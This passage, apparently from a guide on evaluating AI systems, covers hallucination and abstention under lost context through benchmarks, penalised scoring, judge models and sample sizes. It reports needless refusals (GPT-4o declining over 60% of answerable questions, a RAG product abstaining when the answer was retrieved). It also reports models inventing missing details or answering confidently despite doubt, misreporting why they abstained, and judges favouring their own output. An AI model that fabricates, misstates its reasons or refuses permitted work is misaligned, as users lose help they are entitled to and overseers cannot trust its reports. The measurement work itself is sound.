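Suppose a team tests three assistants on 1,000 questions, 50 of which have lost their context. The first assistant answers every question, the second uses the earlier loss detector (h = 0.8, f = 0.1), and the third answers only when it is extremely confident.

| Assistant | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of answers wrong | Points per question, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
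| Answers everything | 922 | 78 | 0 | 7.8% | +0.22 |
| Uses the detector | 816 | 49 | 135 | 5.7% | +0.38 |
| Extremely cautious | 196 | 4 | 800 | 2.0% | +0.16 |

The assistant that answers everything has the highest accuracy. The cautious one has the lowest hallucination rate, here the share of answers that are wrong, but it helps only a fifth of customers. The one with the detector has the best penalised score. At a penalty of 1, the assistant that answers everything would have the best score instead, so the team has to choose the penalty before it sees the results.

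Real models differ in the same way. A different model leads on each measure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of a factual test without supporting context. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

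That net score uses a penalty of 1. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong, so at the shop's penalty of 9 it would lose about 1.3 points per question, while Carbon would gain about 0.2. Models have improved quickly on this measure. Only three scored above 0 when *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test, and the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

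### Questions whose answers are known to be absent

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied penalised scoring to commercial RAG products. They took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and collected one web document for each. They found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those questions as "canaries". A product that is supposed to answer only from its documents should decline all 18.

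They uploaded the same documents to products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, and asked every question three times. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and an abstention scored 0, but the products were not told this. Any answer to a canary counted as wrong, even if it was factually right. They also recalculated the scores with a penalty of 9. (The last figure in the bottom row follows from their other results.)

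| System | Right | Abstained | Canaries answered | Points, L = 4 | Points, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | +0.86 | +0.76 |
| Gemini RAG (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | +0.79 | +0.59 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | +0.77 | +0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval | 28.6% | 16.0% | exempt | −1.93 | −4.7 |

When the three products answered, they were right 97–98% of the time, but they differed far more in whether they answered. Gemini's product was the most accurate and answered 53 of its 54 canary trials. OpenAI's product scored best at every penalty, though at a penalty of 4 its lead over Gemini's narrowly missed statistical significance.

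All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They disclose this, hid the products' names from the judges and published their logs, and their product did not come first. They found afterwards that the other two products had received an instruction to decline when the documents had no answer, but theirs had not. This makes their product's low canary rate more impressive, but it also means the products were not compared under the same conditions.

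The products' ranking depends on how canaries are scored and how common they are. Gemini answered 53 canaries, and 33 of those answers were factually right. If those 33 counted as right, Gemini would score about 0.70 points at a penalty of 9 and CustomGPT.ai about 0.67, the reverse of the published order. But canaries made up only 1.8% of the questions. If they made up 5%, the loss rate in the running example, CustomGPT.ai would lead by about 0.63 to 0.59, even with correct guesses counted as right. A team that looks only at the overall score could therefore choose the wrong product for its own loss rate.

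Eighteen questions is also a very small sample. The published 95% interval for CustomGPT.ai's canary rate, 9–29%, treats 54 trials as independent, although they are the same 18 questions repeated. Three failures in 18 questions give an interval of about 6–39%. By do Rosario and colleagues' own account, the canaries can't separate their product from OpenAI's. The difference from Gemini's is large enough to remain clear even with so few questions.

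### Tracing a failure to its cause

For each failure in their pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues checked whether the answer was in the retrieved text. They attributed the failure to the search if the answer was missing, and to the generation step if it was there but the model didn't use it. They also looked for mistakes by the judge.

In a third of CustomGPT.ai's pilot failures, the product retrieved the answer but did not use it, so a better search engine would not fix these failures. One passage of the paper describes all of them as abstentions, while another includes wrong answers, so the exact share of needless abstentions is unclear.

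The main test provided only a rougher signal, which was whether a product returned any sources with its reply. Excluding the canaries, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's came with sources. Most errors therefore came from retrieved text that didn't settle the question or that the model misread. An alarm triggered only by empty results would have missed nearly all of these errors.

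CustomGPT.ai also abstained 289 times when its documents contained the answer, and 258 of these replies had no citations. The researchers conclude that the product declined because its search found nothing. If so, it responded correctly to lost context, and the fix is to improve the search rather than lower the threshold for answering. But a reply that declines has little to cite, so the citations could be missing even if the search found relevant passages. Determining which explanation is right would require a log of the retrieved passages.

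### What abstention benchmarks add

Public benchmarks can't replace a test of the shop's own system, but they show which settings are worth testing, such as how long the model reasons. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, including mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. The models often invented the missing details, and some expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

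Those models are old, but later results are similar. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of robot planning that includes instructions referring to objects missing from the image, found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning settings. Without retrieval, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models that Thakur and colleagues could compare, and raised it in none. Many abstentions became claims that the item asked about didn't exist. With retrieved passages, the effect varied by model. Reasoning did reduce fabrication in the tool experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, perhaps because their agents had results to inspect. A team should test with reasoning on and off, using its own kind of context.

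Another useful measure is whether the model gives the right reason for abstaining. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) damaged the context of answerable questions in six ways, such as removing a fact or adding a contradiction, at three levels of severity. The model should still answer at the lowest level, so the test also detects needless refusals. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made but refused over 60% of the answerable questions. When only refusals with the right reason counted, the best score was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with several. Models often cited missing information whatever the real fault was, so a shop that trusted this explanation would try to fix the wrong problem.

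Search can make models less likely to abstain when they should. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because, for example, they concerned the future or rested on a false premise. With search, correct answers rose from about 56% to 69%, while correct abstentions fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Among the other eight, correct abstentions fell by about 2.5 points on average.

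Retrieval had the opposite effect for Thakur and colleagues, probably because their questions were different. A model can often tell from the wording alone that nobody knows who will win a future election, and search results may only distract it. A question about a new kind of horse armour looks ordinary until the model retrieves a page that lists every kind except that one. Silent context loss usually resembles the horse armour case. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini abstained less after a run of answerable questions, so some test questions should come late in a conversation.

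In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with an option to abstain. They then replaced the right answer with another wrong one.

| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
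| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Astra's 74.1% is less impressive than it looks, because Astra abstained nearly as often when the right answer was available. However, its other scores imply that about nine in ten of the answers it did give in that condition were right, compared with fewer than six in ten for Sol. The models had no source papers, so Astra was probably right to abstain in many cases because it didn't know the answer. To find out whether an abstention was false, a team has to ask the question again and require an answer.

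### Errors by the judge

Thousands of replies are too many for people to read, so teams usually have another model sort them, and its mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose 2% of replies are fabrications, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the good replies. It will report a rate of 3.8%. If h is the judge's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is

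(reported rate − f) / (h − f).

The corrected rate here is (0.0376 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 2%. The correction needs good estimates of h and f, so at low rates it is often easier to have a person read every flagged reply and check a random sample of the rest for misses.

The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with people on 88% of replies. A judge that misclassified 12% of good replies and 12% of bad ones would turn a true fabrication rate of 2% into a measured rate of 13.5%. The *AbstentionBench* judge's prompt, reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), also includes the label for whether the model should have abstained, which could bias the verdict. It is safer to give the judge only the question, the context and the reply, and compare its verdict with the label afterwards.

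Judges may also favour their own output. Muhamed and colleagues had models check test questions written by models, and the models approved 91.0% of their own questions but 82.1% of other models'. Do Rosario and colleagues used three judges from different companies, which agreed unanimously on 98.9% of answers. In one run, 815 answers were temporarily missing a judge's vote. Restoring those votes changed 12 grades, 10 of them in CustomGPT.ai's favour.

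The test software can fail silently too. In a rehearsal, the same researchers found that their abstention classifier had stopped working without reporting an error, and its fallback would have marked every abstention as a wrong answer. Giving the software a few replies with known outcomes before each run would catch this.

### How many cases a test needs

To measure a rate p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, a team needs about

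n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

cases. For a fabrication rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.0001, or about 750. Each version of the test needs that many, so five versions need about 3,750 replies. This is affordable, since Do Rosario and colleagues collected and graded about 12,000 replies for under $900. The cases have to be different questions, because 750 rewordings of the laptop question would mostly measure one weakness.

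Comparing two systems takes fewer cases if both answer the same questions. Suppose fabrications rise from 15 in 750 to 24 in 750 after a change. If the two versions answered different questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. But if they answered the same questions, and the change caused 12 new fabrications while removing 3, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

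### What to test again after a change

Any change to the model, the prompt or the retriever can alter how the system handles lost context, even if its accuracy stays the same on questions whose context is intact.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | All five versions, and the sorting of questions by what memory can answer |
| Prompt or output format | All five versions, with particular attention to false abstentions |
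| Retriever, re-ranker or number of passages | The whole pipeline on intact, irrelevant and misleading versions, and the questions with absent answers |
| Code that shortens results or summarises conversations | The truncated version, and questions late in a conversation |
| Confidence score or threshold | The penalised score for each version, recalculated from stored replies if the replies themselves are unchanged |
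| Judge | The stored replies, marked again by the old and new judges |

A single instruction can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three older models abstained on none of 100 questions that lacked the necessary evidence. When instructed to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 62. A prompt that works with one model may therefore be less reliable with another.

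The system also needs to be retested after its search is improved, because correct abstention can fall. Across the 12 models that Thakur and colleagues compared, correct abstention averaged 59.4% with plain keyword search, 54.7% with combined keyword and meaning-based search, and 49.8% when query rewriting and re-ranking were added to the combined search.

Between full tests, a team can run ten questions of each version every day. Fifty replies are far too few to detect a rise in fabrication from 2% to 4%, but they will quickly show if someone has disabled the fail-closed check.
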